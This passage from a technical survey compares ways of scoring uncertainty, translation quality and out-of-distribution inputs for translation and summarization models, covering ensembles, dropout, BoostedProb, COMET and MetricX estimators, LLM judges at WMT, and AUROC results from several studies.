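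A second version of RainProof compares outputs with examples instead of with the uniform distribution. The developer runs the model on a set of in-domain inputs and averages the next-token distributions within each output into one. The system does the same for a new output and uses the divergence from the closest example as the score. Suppose the only example averages to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 over the four words, and a new output averages to 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The two have the same entropy, but the divergence between them is 1.2 bits because they put most of their probability on different words.

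This version loses some of the practical advantage because it needs in-domain inputs and one model run on each of them in advance. About 1,200 inputs were enough in tests on dialogue. It needs no further model run for a new output, but the comparison took about 90 milliseconds, versus 2 for the uniform version.

### Disagreement between runs

A flat distribution, like the one in the last row of the table, can reflect aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales separate the two with an ensemble. They trained ten translation models that differed only in their random starting weights, and averaged the predictions. The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves the part due to disagreement, which estimates epistemic uncertainty:

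$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of model *m* and $\bar p$ is the average over all *M* models. Suppose there are two models and two possible words. If both models give each word a probability of 0.5, the total is 1 bit, each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, and *I* is zero. If one model gives the words 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average is still 0.5 each and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's own entropy is only 0.47 bits, so *I* is 0.53 bits.

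Nobody can compute this exactly for whole outputs, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. Malinin and Gales average the token-level values along the outputs that the ensemble finds. They also introduce reverse mutual information (RMI), which for a single output *y* of *T* tokens they estimate as

$$\mathrm{RMI} \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{\bar p(y \mid x)}{p_m(y \mid x)}$$

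RMI is large when some models assign the output a much lower probability than the ensemble as a whole does. The ensemble computes all these probabilities while translating, so RMI requires no extra runs. However, the ensemble itself requires training ten models and running all ten on every input.

Dropout avoids the extra training. It switches off random units of the network during training, and a developer who leaves it on afterwards gets a slightly different network on each run. *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) uses 30 such runs to estimate how much the probabilities vary.

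Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, compare the translations themselves. The variance of a number is half the average squared difference between two random draws. Translations cannot be subtracted from one another, so Xiao and colleagues measure the difference between two of them as 1 minus their BLEU score. If $y_1$ to $y_N$ are translations from *N* dropout runs, then

$$\mathrm{BLEUVar} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\bigl(1-\mathrm{BLEU}(y_i,y_j)\bigr)^2$$

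With ten runs, the system writes ten complete translations and makes 90 comparisons. It then returns the translation most similar to the others.

Xiao and colleagues gave Dutch sentences to a German–English model. Dutch and German share much of their vocabulary, so the input looked plausible, but the model's ten translations of a Dutch sentence often had little in common, and BLEUVar was high. The extra runs were less useful on German text. With 4.6 million training pairs, all the scores they compared performed about equally well on in-domain German, and dropout helped mainly when training data was scarce.

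BLEUVar also rises when the translations are good paraphrases of each other, because BLEU counts shared wording. A later method, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and then computes the entropy over the groups. It still needs several outputs for every input, and Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, class its compute requirements as high.

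These 2020 results come from models trained from scratch for one language pair. With a pre-trained model, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that MD usually detected unfamiliar text better than ensembles did. More recent work compares different models instead of retrained copies of one. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), epistemic uncertainty rose as ROUGE fell on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. The correlation was weak (−0.213) but in the expected direction, whereas the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty rose with ROUGE.

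### High confidence on unfamiliar text

The averaged predictions of ten models can still be overconfident far from the training data. Malinin and Gales trained such an ensemble to translate English into German. When they gave it French or German sentences, it copied many of them unchanged and with high confidence. Its total uncertainty was lower on these sentences than on English ones.

The link between probability and quality can reverse. Darrin and colleagues found that more probable translations were better on in-domain text but worse on OOD text. A system that withheld the least probable translations would therefore discard good translations of OOD text.

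Malinin and Gales answer that disagreement among the models in an ensemble can reveal failures that the models' confidence doesn't. RMI, a measure of this disagreement, was much less affected by the copying and ranked French sentences as more uncertain than English ones about 80% of the time. But an ensemble can only reveal a failure if its models fail differently. When Vazhentsev and colleagues repeated the French test with mBART, most of the ensemble scores did worse than guessing.

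Another remedy is to have a stronger model score the finished translation by computing the probability it would have given to each token. Dinh and Niehues recommend this for weak models. It requires one additional run and a second model, which may have been trained on text that the first was not.

Neither remedy makes single-run probabilities trustworthy on very strange input. The objection matters less for a developer whose users mostly submit in-domain text, because few inputs are far enough from the training data for distance to flag, yet the outputs still vary in quality.

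### Several good outputs

The other main objection is that good wordings share the probability, but this also happens with familiar text. In the second row of the table, "begin" has a probability of only 0.49 because the training data contains both "I will start" and "I will begin".

Dinh and Niehues checked how common this is by comparing speech transcription and speech translation in Whisper. They asked people which of the model's top candidates at each step were valid. Transcription usually had one valid candidate, with a probability close to 1, while translation usually had more than one, and the probabilities were spread out. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports the same effect in question answering. When a question had several right answers, correct answers looked about as uncertain as wrong ones.

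Their correction, BoostedProb, adds together the probabilities of the leading candidates. At each step it sorts the tokens by probability and looks for the last large drop between neighbours. With $p_{(i)}$ for the *i*-th highest probability, a drop counts as large if

$$p_{(i)} - p_{(i+1)} > \max\bigl(0.3\,p_{(i)},\; 0.005\bigr)$$

The tokens above that drop are called dominant. If the model selected a dominant token, its score is the total probability of all dominant tokens. Otherwise, the score is the selected token's own probability. In the second row of the table, the only large drop comes after "start", so "begin" scores 0.98, while "stop" would still score 0.01. The output's score is the average of its token scores, and computing it requires no extra model run.

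Dinh and Niehues tested BoostedProb on 19 combinations of model, task and language. Its average Pearson correlation with quality was 0.268, compared with 0.083 for raw probability and 0.208 for entropy. Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two scores follow a straight line. The comparison with raw probability probably overstates BoostedProb's advantage. An earlier version of the paper defines raw probability as the product over all tokens, and several figures are the same in both versions. Some of the gain may therefore come from averaging, which removes the penalty for length. Entropy was also averaged, so that comparison is fairer.

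The gains were largest in translation. On XSum summaries, BoostedProb scored 0.21 with each of two smaller models, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for entropy, but all three scores were close to zero with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Summary quality was itself measured as the probability that another model, BART, assigned to the summary given the article, so these figures are weak evidence either way.

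BoostedProb assumes that the leading candidates are all good. If a model splits its probability between two names and only one is right, the wrong name gets the combined score of both. Weak models cause a similar problem. The smallest Whisper model translated a Chinese sentence about trains and cars as "There we have it." After "There we", its dominant tokens were "are", "have" and "go", which are common continuations unrelated to the source. BoostedProb raised the score of this hallucination, and for very weak models it did worse than raw probability.

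An ordinary output layer uses the softmax function, which forces the probabilities of all tokens to add up to 1, so two synonyms cannot both have probabilities close to 1. In their 2026 paper, Dinh and Niehues add a second output layer, the Sigmoid Head, which gives each token its own score between 0 and 1. At each step, training raises the score of the reference token and lowers the scores of ten other tokens drawn at random. The draw excludes dominant tokens because they may be valid alternatives. The original model stays unchanged and still generates the output.

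The table shows Pearson correlations with quality for Tower, a language model specialized in translation. The first row uses an automatic quality metric, XCOMET. The other two use human ratings of translations by other systems and are averages over several languages.

| Translations from English | Raw probability | BoostedProb | Sigmoid Head | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower's own, into German | 0.148 | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.562 |
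| Other systems', general text | 0.058 | 0.170 | 0.217 | 0.377 |
| Other systems', biomedical text | 0.098 | 0.314 | 0.325 | 0.197 |

CometKiwi may have an unfair advantage in the first row, because XCOMET belongs to the same family of models. On biomedical text, which is unlike the ratings CometKiwi learned from, both corrected scores beat it. The Sigmoid Head adds little to BoostedProb there, and unlike BoostedProb, it requires the model's training data.

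A further test, with another translation model, DeltaLM, supports the diagnosis. The Sigmoid Head's correlation was only 0.209 when the random draw could include dominant tokens, and 0.508 when the draw excluded them. Sampling many outputs was no substitute for either correction. The entropy of ten sampled translations had a correlation of 0.093 on Tower's own German translations, although it had reached 0.302 in the 2025 paper on a different test set.

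These corrections deal with sentences that have several good translations, but they do not help when the source is ambiguous and the model settles on one reading. In *Why Don't You Know?*, models answered underspecified questions with low uncertainty, often lower than for questions they got wrong.

Wu and Monz (2025), in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, train a translation model to assign higher probabilities to better translations. For each source sentence, they collect 16 translations from GPT-4o-mini, score them with a large version of CometKiwi, and adjust the model so that its log-probabilities correlate with those scores. About 2,000 source sentences per language pair were enough for a 13-billion-parameter Tower model to outperform the standard CometKiwi at ranking English–German translations. They also found that such a model scores its own translations much higher than it scores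 those of other systems. This bias matters less in selective generation, where every output comes from the same model. Wu and Monz used no human ratings directly, but their training scores came from CometKiwi, which compares each translation with its source.

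## The case for comparing the output with its source

Wu and Monz needed scores from CometKiwi because their translator's own probabilities did not separate its good translations from its poor ones well enough. Cases like this support the general argument for quality estimation, which is that quality depends on how the output relates to its source, so a score computed without comparing the two is only an indirect estimate.

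The Mahalanobis formula does not measure whether a source and its output agree. "The staff were very friendly and helpful" is a good translation of one German hotel review, but a hallucination when the source is about opening the windows. Similarly, if a system swapped the translations of two sentences from its own training domain, both sources would have a low input distance and both outputs would resemble the training references, yet both translations would be useless. The output distance might rise a little, since the decoder's vectors also depend on the source.

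This argument is weaker against the model's probabilities, because $p(y \mid x)$ depends on both texts. But the same network produces the output and scores it, so if it has learned the wrong meaning of a word, it will tend to give the wrong translation a high probability. A separate model with different training data may have learned the word correctly.

### Estimators trained on human ratings

COMET-QE has a simple design. XLM-R, a language model that learned from text in about a hundred languages, turns the source into a vector *s* and the translation into a vector *t*. The system joins these to their coordinate-by-coordinate product and to the absolute difference between them, and a small neural network *f* converts the result into a predicted rating:

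$$\hat r = f\bigl([\,s;\; t;\; s \odot t;\; |s-t|\,]\bigr)$$

Training reduces the squared difference between $\hat r$ and a human rating. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes training first on direct assessments and then on MQM scores. Direct assessments are single scores from 0 to 100, mostly from non-experts.

CometKiwi instead feeds the source and the translation into its language model together, so each layer can combine information from a word and its counterpart in the other language. According to Lavie and colleagues, it was trained on ratings from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019 and from MLQE-PE, a public collection of rated translations.

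MetricX is Google's series of estimators. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) built the latest version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, by converting Gemma 3, an open language model with 12 billion parameters, from a text generator into an encoder. The model averages the encoder's vectors over all tokens and computes a single score from the average. The input names both languages, which helps the model recognize when a phrase should be left untranslated. They trained it first on direct assessments in nearly 50 language pairs, then added MQM scores, which exist for only a few pairs. They also mixed in artificial bad translations of kinds that are rare in the contest data, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

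MetricX also comes in a version that uses a reference, and comparing the two shows roughly how much a reference adds. On 2024 contest data, the version without a reference agreed with human raters on 55.0% of pairs of English–German translations, and the version with one agreed on 55.7%. The version without a reference did slightly better on English–Spanish and one percentage point worse on Japanese–Chinese.

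A trained estimator needs only one run per translation and generates no text. COMET-QE and CometKiwi have roughly half a billion parameters each, while MetricX-25 is bigger than many translation models. The main expense is the human ratings used for training. Zouhar and colleagues collected about 25,000 of them for biomedical texts, from linguists with medical experience who earned between $27.50 and $37.50 an hour.

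### A second translator as the judge

Prism does not need ratings. It uses a separate multilingual translation model to compute the perplexity of the finished translation. The version that Ren and colleagues used was trained on 99.8 million sentence pairs in 39 languages. Such pairs are much easier to collect than ratings because people translate texts for their own reasons and publish the results.

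Scoring a translation is faster than producing one, since the second model can process all the translation's tokens at once. But Prism has the same problem with synonyms as any other perplexity measure.

### Similarity across languages

Some encoders place sentences from many languages in one shared space, so that a sentence and its translation get nearly the same vector. LASER was trained to translate by compressing each sentence into a single vector, from which a decoder produces the translation, so the vector must carry the meaning. LaBSE was trained on pairs of translations to pull the two vectors of a pair together and push other sentences away. SONAR, which covers 200 languages, combines translation through a single vector with a penalty on the distance between the vectors of a sentence and its translation. All three need large collections of translated sentences but no quality ratings.

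The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the source vector *s* and the output vector *t*:

$$\cos(s,t) = \frac{s \cdot t}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when the output and source vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Like MD and RMD, it measures how close embeddings are, but it compares the output with its own source, whereas MD and RMD compare a text with the training data.

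In the following two-dimensional example, the training outputs have mean (1, 1) and variance 1 in each coordinate, so their average MD is 2. For simplicity, the example uses the same space for both scores, although in practice MD uses the translator's own vectors and the cosine uses vectors from a separate encoder.

| | Source | Output | MD of the output | Cosine with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
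| Familiar topic, detached output | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 1² + 1² = 2 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar topic, faithful output | (6, 0) | (6, 1) | 5² + 0² = 25 | 0.99 |

The detached output is as typical of the training data as can be expected, so MD does not flag it. The faithful output lies five standard deviations out, so a system that abstains at high MD would withhold a good translation.

Cosine similarity misses smaller errors. A translation that drops a "not" shares nearly all its words with the correct one, and its vector may hardly differ. BLASER is meant to correct this by adding human judgment. The reference-free version of BLASER 2.0 combines the SONAR vectors of the source and translation much as COMET-QE does, then predicts how similar in meaning people would rate the two texts on a scale from 1 to 5. Training it takes little compute because the encoder stays fixed and only a small network on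 top is trained.

### Entailment checks for summaries

Because a summary is much shorter than its article, it is better to test whether the article supports everything in the summary than whether the two have the same meaning. Entailment models learn from pairs of short texts that people have labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Ren and colleagues give such a model the article as the first text and the summary as the second, and call the result the NLI score, after natural language inference.

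News articles are far longer than the sentences in most entailment training data. SummaC, a checker from 2022, therefore splits both the article and the summary into sentences. It computes an entailment probability for every pair of article and summary sentences, keeps the highest value for each summary sentence, and averages these. For example, if a three-sentence article gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.92 and 0.10 for the first summary sentence and 0.03, 0.08 and 0.12 for the second, the summary scores (0.92 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.52. An editor can also see from the low value that the second sentence needs checking. A 30-sentence article with a two-sentence summary takes 60 short runs of the entailment model, and the method can reject a true sentence that combines facts from two places in the article.

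MiniCheck, from 2024, is a small model trained on artificial examples in which a claim is supported only by several sentences read together. It was nearly as good as GPT-4 at spotting unsupported claims, at a small fraction of the cost.

A good summary must do more than be supported by the article. A summary that repeats a trivial sentence from the article still passes an entailment test. Even "All images are copyrighted" could pass if the copyright line under a web page's photographs ended up in the article text.

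### Accuracy in the latest contests

A general-purpose language model can also judge the translation, without any training on ratings. An evaluator gives it the source and the translation and asks for a score, sometimes having it list the errors first.

The 2025 WMT contest compared such judges with trained estimators in two ways. Lavie and colleagues test how well an evaluator ranks translation systems by checking, for each pair of systems, whether it reaches the same conclusion as the human raters, taking into account how certain each is. For single segments, they check whether the evaluator and the raters agree on which of two translations of the same source is better, or on whether the two are tied. Both measures run from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over 14 language pairs.

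| Evaluator | What it receives | Ranking systems | Ranking segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a prompt | source, output | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA-v2 (GPT-4.1 mini with a prompt) | source, output | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free | source, output | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi | source, output | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-cand | output only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Sentinel-src | source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |
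| chrF | output, reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |

The organizers include the two Sentinel models to find out how well an evaluator can do without information it should need. Sentinel-cand never receives the source, yet it beat CometKiwi on both measures. This weakens the case for quality estimation, because an estimator may receive the source and still base most of its score on how the translation reads. One explanation is that few outputs of current systems are unrelated to their source, so much of the difference between them is in wording. But the contest also included sets of deliberately difficult examples, which showed that evaluators could be misled by fluent text that was irrelevant to the source.

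Sentinel-src is evidence for the other side of the argument. It gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can be right only when the human raters rated two translations equally, which seems to have happened for about a fifth of the pairs. Input distance would do no better in this test, for the same reason. This limitation matters less in selective generation, where each source has one output and the system ranks outputs of different sources.

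Developers also use estimators to tune translation systems, which inflates those systems' scores. When Lavie and colleagues left such systems out, reference-free MetricX's accuracy at ranking systems rose from 0.681 to 0.747, while GEMBA-v2's rose by less than 0.01. The translation model that Wu and Monz had trained with CometKiwi's scores finished below CometKiwi on both measures in the full contest.

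In 2026, language models took the lead on segments as well. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) quotes contest results averaged over eight language directions. The segment measure, which is new, takes pairs of translations and correlates the difference between their automatic scores with the difference between their human ratings.

| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Segments | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
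| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | no | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| CometKiwi | no | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The evaluator gemba-poly, which uses an older open model, was behind chrF on both measures, although the Hunyuan team writes that all evaluators based on language models clearly beat conventional metrics. The jump from 2025 is also partly due to the contest's new design. WMT announced that the 2026 references would be corrected or automatically selected machine translations, whereas professional translators wrote the earlier ones from scratch. The change may have hurt the metrics that depend on references. Even so, the best evaluators now work without a reference, and they lead by a wide margin.

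The team also compared its own judge, TransRubric, with ten annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. TransRubric agreed with expert-revised scores on which of two translations was better in 59.9% of pairs, compared with an average of 54.7% for the annotators, though three of the ten did better than TransRubric. Its scores varied by 3.3 points between runs, while scores varied by 15.6 points between annotators, but repeated runs of one program would be expected to vary less than scores from different people.

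Translation developers have begun to rely on these judges. *North Small Translate*, a 2026 report on a translation model from the company Cohere, used GPT-5.6 Sol to score translations without references because it found that older learned metrics no longer tracked human ratings well. The 2025 results support this choice for ranking translation systems but not for scoring individual segments, where MetricX-25 was ahead of GPT-4.1.

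A judge of this kind costs far more to run than a Mahalanobis distance. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) tried to build a cheap one for the 2026 contest. They used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, asked for scores without explanations, and sent up to 20 segments at a time. Scoring the test data still took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens. Smaller models may reduce the cost. The programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the contest's findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

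*Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of translated memes, cites evidence that language models favour their own output when they act as judges, so a developer should not let a model grade itself. It also cites work in which quality estimation metrics gave higher scores to literal translations of idioms, which are often wrong.

Equally good translations can also score differently depending on the language. *XQ-MEval* (2026) found this when it tested nine metrics on artificial translations of controlled quality. A system that abstains below a fixed score would then withhold more good output in one language than in another, unless its developers set a separate threshold for each language.

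### Estimators outside their own training data

The main objection to all these tools is that they have training data too, so a quality estimator might have the same problem with unfamiliar text as the translator.

Zouhar and colleagues tested this with their biomedical ratings, which cover 21 translation systems and 11 language directions. The biomedical texts share fewer words with the usual contest domains than those domains share with one another. Raters found no errors in 72% of the biomedical segments, compared with 45% in the contest data, but the errors they did find in the biomedical segments were worse.

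Comparing Kendall's tau directly between the two domains would be misleading, because tau also depends on how much the translations in each set differ in quality. The researchers therefore measured how far each metric's tau exceeded the average of three formulas that only count shared words or characters. These formulas aren't trained, so distance from training data can't affect them. Metrics trained on ratings had a much smaller advantage over these formulas on biomedical text than on contest text, and sometimes none. Metrics that use a pre-trained model without ratings, such as Prism, showed no such drop.

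The weakness comes from the ratings. Training XLM-R on more biomedical text did not improve COMET, although it did improve a metric that uses the same language model without ratings. But adding 1,000 biomedical ratings raised COMET's tau from 0.287 to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. Prism is easier to adapt, because further training its translator on translated text from the new domain was enough.

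The drop is relative, though. COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text, so switching to word counting there would have reduced accuracy. The study covers only one unfamiliar domain and assumes that the counting formulas work equally well everywhere.

Later results are consistent with this. In the tests by Dinh and Niehues, corrected probabilities did better than CometKiwi on biomedical text, though worse on general text. CometKiwi's poor results at WMT in 2025 may have a similar cause. It was trained on ratings of single sentences, but the contest had moved to segments of about a paragraph, in a wider range of languages and with sources chosen to be difficult. Lavie and colleagues list these changes as possible reasons for the unusual rankings.

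Language-model judges are not deliberately trained on contest ratings that they could overfit, yet Zouhar and colleagues found a very large drop on biomedical text for them too. They could not explain the drop because the companies do not publish their models' training data. They tested models from 2023, and today's are much stronger, but *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* still reports that agreement with human raters varies widely between domains and language pairs.

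The remaining argument for quality estimation is that the translator and the estimator have different gaps in their training data. A sentence can be far from the translator's training data but close to the estimator's, in which case the estimator catches an error that the translator's own scores would miss. Rare languages are the exception, because both models have had little text to learn from. For Northern Sámi, Garland and Berger had no rated translations to develop their judge on, and neither of them speaks the language. So they took 2,000 segments, assumed that half were free of errors, and damaged the other half with stray words, omissions and wrong punctuation.

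## Which score best spots unfamiliar text?

Detecting unfamiliar text is easier than estimating quality. If a model was trained on BBC articles, a detector only has to score a Reddit post higher than a BBC article, even if the model would summarize the post well. Detectors are also easier to test, because researchers know which collection each text came from and need no human ratings. In the studies below, the positives are texts from other collections, and the negatives are unseen texts from the collection the model was trained on.

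### News, dialogues and translated sentences

Ren and colleagues ran their BBC summarizer on five other collections. CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom, which covers 38 publications, are near-OOD. The Reddit stories, the forum threads of ForumSum and the casual dialogues of SAMSum are far-OOD. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit stories | ForumSum | SAMSum |
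|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input MD | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input RMD | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Input binary logits | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Output MD | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output RMD | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| NLI score | 0.440 | 0.469 | 0.709 | 0.638 | 0.743 |

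All the distance scores separate far-OOD text from BBC articles almost perfectly, so the news collections are a better test of which score works best. On CNN/DailyMail, input MD is not much better than guessing, but subtracting the background distance improves it a great deal. Perplexity is worse than guessing on this collection because the model tends to be more confident about CNN articles than about BBC ones. Averaging perplexity over ten dropout runs took ten times the computation and raised its AUROC to only 0.497.

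The output scores beat the input scores on CNN/DailyMail, except for binary logits. Ren and colleagues suggest that poor summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from the human-written references. If so, output distance partly detects bad summaries rather than unfamiliar articles, and it might work less well for a model that wrote good summaries of CNN articles.

The nearest-neighbour score, applied to input embeddings, had its one success on CNN/DailyMail, where it reached 0.887 and beat input RMD. On Newsroom it reached only 0.743, far below RMD's 0.930.

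For translation, Ren and colleagues trained a basic Transformer on the English–French data from the 2015 WMT contest. They tested it on news, online discussions of news, five specialized collections and Reddit comments. The in-domain sentences came from a held-out part of the training collection.

| Score | News 2014 | Law | Medical | Koran | IT | Subtitles | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
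| Input MD | 0.534 | 0.511 | 0.704 | 0.737 | 0.828 | 0.900 | 0.668 |
| Input RMD | 0.798 | 0.389 | 0.840 | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.943 |
| Output RMD | 0.786 | 0.355 | 0.845 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 | 0.922 |
| Perplexity | 0.570 | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.657 | 0.343 | 0.359 | 0.633 |
| Prism | 0.445 | 0.459 | 0.565 | 0.716 | 0.604 | 0.577 | 0.699 |
| COMET (no reference) | 0.484 | 0.435 | 0.543 | 0.632 | 0.619 | 0.518 | 0.724 |

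Here the input scores do slightly better than the output scores in most columns, and RMD again improves on MD nearly everywhere. Perplexity's AUROC of 0.343 on IT texts means that in about two thirds of comparisons, perplexity was lower for the IT sentence than for the in-domain one. Treating low perplexity as the warning sign would raise the AUROC on IT texts to 0.657 but lower it on the Koran to 0.343, and a developer can't know in advance which kind of text a user will submit.

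COMET and Prism are also close to chance in most columns. This isn't really a flaw, because both estimate quality, and a good translation of an unfamiliar sentence should score well.

### The legal texts

None of the scores that Ren and colleagues compared flagged the legal texts. The highest AUROC was 0.511, and RMD scored legal sentences as more typical of the training data than the held-out sentences.

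To find out why, Ren and colleagues took 1,000 examples from each collection and measured what share of their distinct words and phrases also occurs in the in-domain data. The last column is the geometric mean of the shares for phrases of one to four words.

| Test set | Single words shared | Two-word phrases shared | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out in-domain | 45.4% | 16.8% | 8.3% |
| Law | 48.8% | 16.1% | 7.7% |
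| News 2014 | 39.0% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| Medical | 33.5% | 10.7% | 4.3% |
| IT | 35.9% | 10.6% | 4.0% |
| Subtitles | 38.6% | 10.9% | 2.8% |

The legal texts are about as close to the training data as the held-out sentences are, and every other collection is much farther away. Ren and colleagues conclude that this similarity might contribute to the low AUROCs. The model also translated the legal texts better than any other collection, with an average BLEURT score of 0.781, compared with 0.674 for held-out sentences.

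The low AUROC therefore reflects the test more than it reflects RMD. The benchmark counts every text from another collection as OOD, however much it resembles the training data. If the legal texts are familiar to the model, a good distance score should not flag them, which the benchmark counts as an error. A developer checking whether a source of text is safe would want RMD not to flag this one.

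Shared single words don't fully determine the distance, though. Subtitles share nearly as many words with the training data as the 2014 news does, yet input RMD detects subtitles far more reliably than the news (0.969 against 0.798). Subtitles share fewer multi-word phrases with the training data, and the embeddings may also reflect differences in style that a word count misses.

### Shuffled words, foreign languages and speech

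Vazhentsev and colleagues tested plain MD on more unusual inputs. They trained mBART to translate from English into German, and separately into Russian. They gave both models English sentences with the words in random order, French sentences, transcripts of people reading aloud, and Reddit comments. The transcripts are in capital letters without punctuation.

The table compares input MD with two scores based on probabilities. One is the probability of the best translation, corrected for length, which ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. The other is the total uncertainty of an ensemble of five models.

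| Unfamiliar text | German: MD | German: perplexity | German: ensemble | Russian: MD | Russian: perplexity | Russian: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| French | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Speech transcripts | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reddit comments | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

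For the German model, MD does better than the other two scores on every kind of text. Those two fail on French because the model confidently copies much of it. Of the fourteen ensemble scores that Vazhentsev and colleagues computed, seven were below 0.5 on French, including two at 0.17. The best, a version of reverse mutual information, reached 0.86, still below MD. All five models in the ensemble started from the same pre-trained mBART, which may be why they tended to make the same mistake.

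Much of this result is reversed for the Russian model, where perplexity beats MD on three of the four kinds of text, by 0.14 on French and 0.12 on the transcripts. The paper's discussion understates this. It describes the disadvantage of distance-based methods as slight and limited to French and Reddit, and it reports near-perfect detection of the transcripts by MD for both models. Another distance-based method, robust density estimation (RDE), did reach 1.00 on the transcripts but scored only 0.63 on French, so a developer would have had to know which of the two to use.

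Vazhentsev and colleagues do not explain the difference between the models. The alphabet might play a part, though nobody has tested this. A model that has learned to write Russian may be less likely to copy a French sentence in Latin letters, and without confident copying, perplexity would work as intended.

In summarization, MD did not have this problem. The researchers trained separate models from BART, a smaller English-language relative of mBART, on each of four collections: BBC articles, emails with their subject lines, film reviews with a summary of the critics' views, and debate arguments with their topics. They tested each model on the other three collections and on shuffled text from its own. The AUROC of input MD was at least 0.87 in all sixteen tests.

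Perplexity did reasonably well for the BBC model, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.96. For the film-review model, it reached 0.99 on shuffled text but only 0.20 on emails, 0.34 on debates and 0.23 on BBC articles. One ensemble score was just 0.10 on the BBC articles. Critics' views of a film can be summed up in many ways, so this model's perplexity may already have been high on familiar reviews, leaving little room for it to rise on other texts.

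Plain MD did much better in these results than on CNN/DailyMail, where it scored 0.651. This is probably mainly because emails, debates and film reviews differ from one another far more than two news publishers do.

The shuffled sentences are also relevant to RMD's possible weakness with text that resembles neither the training data nor the web. Plain MD detected them with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every translation and summarization test. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test RMD, so it is unknown how much of this ability the subtraction would remove.

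### Closely related languages

Darrin and colleagues built a benchmark for RainProof, their detector based on output probabilities. Some of its tests use languages that are harder to tell apart than French and English, giving Catalan to a Spanish model or Afrikaans to a Dutch one. For example, "apples are usually green, yellow or red" is "Appelen zijn gewoonlijk groen, geel of rood" in Dutch and "Appels is gewoonlik groen, geel of rooi" in Afrikaans. Other tests keep the same language but change the domain, for example from news to medical text or dialogue.

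Darrin and colleagues report that RainProof removes most of the OOD texts and raises the average quality of what remains. They include distance only for completeness, and they compute plain MD rather than RMD. RMD outperformed plain MD in nearly all the tests by Ren and colleagues, so beating plain MD doesn't show that RainProof would beat RMD, particularly on related languages, where no one has measured RMD.

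### The conflict over perplexity

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) repeated both of Ren and colleagues' experiments in *AP-OOD*, and their results make the evidence against perplexity look less strong. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained summarizer on the same BBC collection and trained the same type of translation model on the same English–French data. Some AUROCs were close to the originals, but others were very different.

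| Score and test set | Ren and colleagues | Hofmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, CNN/DailyMail | 0.424 | 0.417 |
| Perplexity, Koran | 0.657 | 0.718 |
| Perplexity, medical | 0.363 | 0.731 |
| Perplexity, IT | 0.343 | 0.913 |
| Perplexity, subtitles | 0.359 | 0.913 |
| Input RMD, CNN/DailyMail | 0.828 | 0.814 |
| Input RMD, IT | 0.959 | 0.882 |
| Output RMD, CNN/DailyMail | 0.958 | 0.934 |
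| Output MD, CNN/DailyMail | 0.944 | 0.627 |

Over the eight translation test sets that the two studies share, perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.46 in the original experiment and 0.72 in the rebuilt one. A sign error alone can't explain the change, because reversing the original score would give only 0.657 on IT texts.

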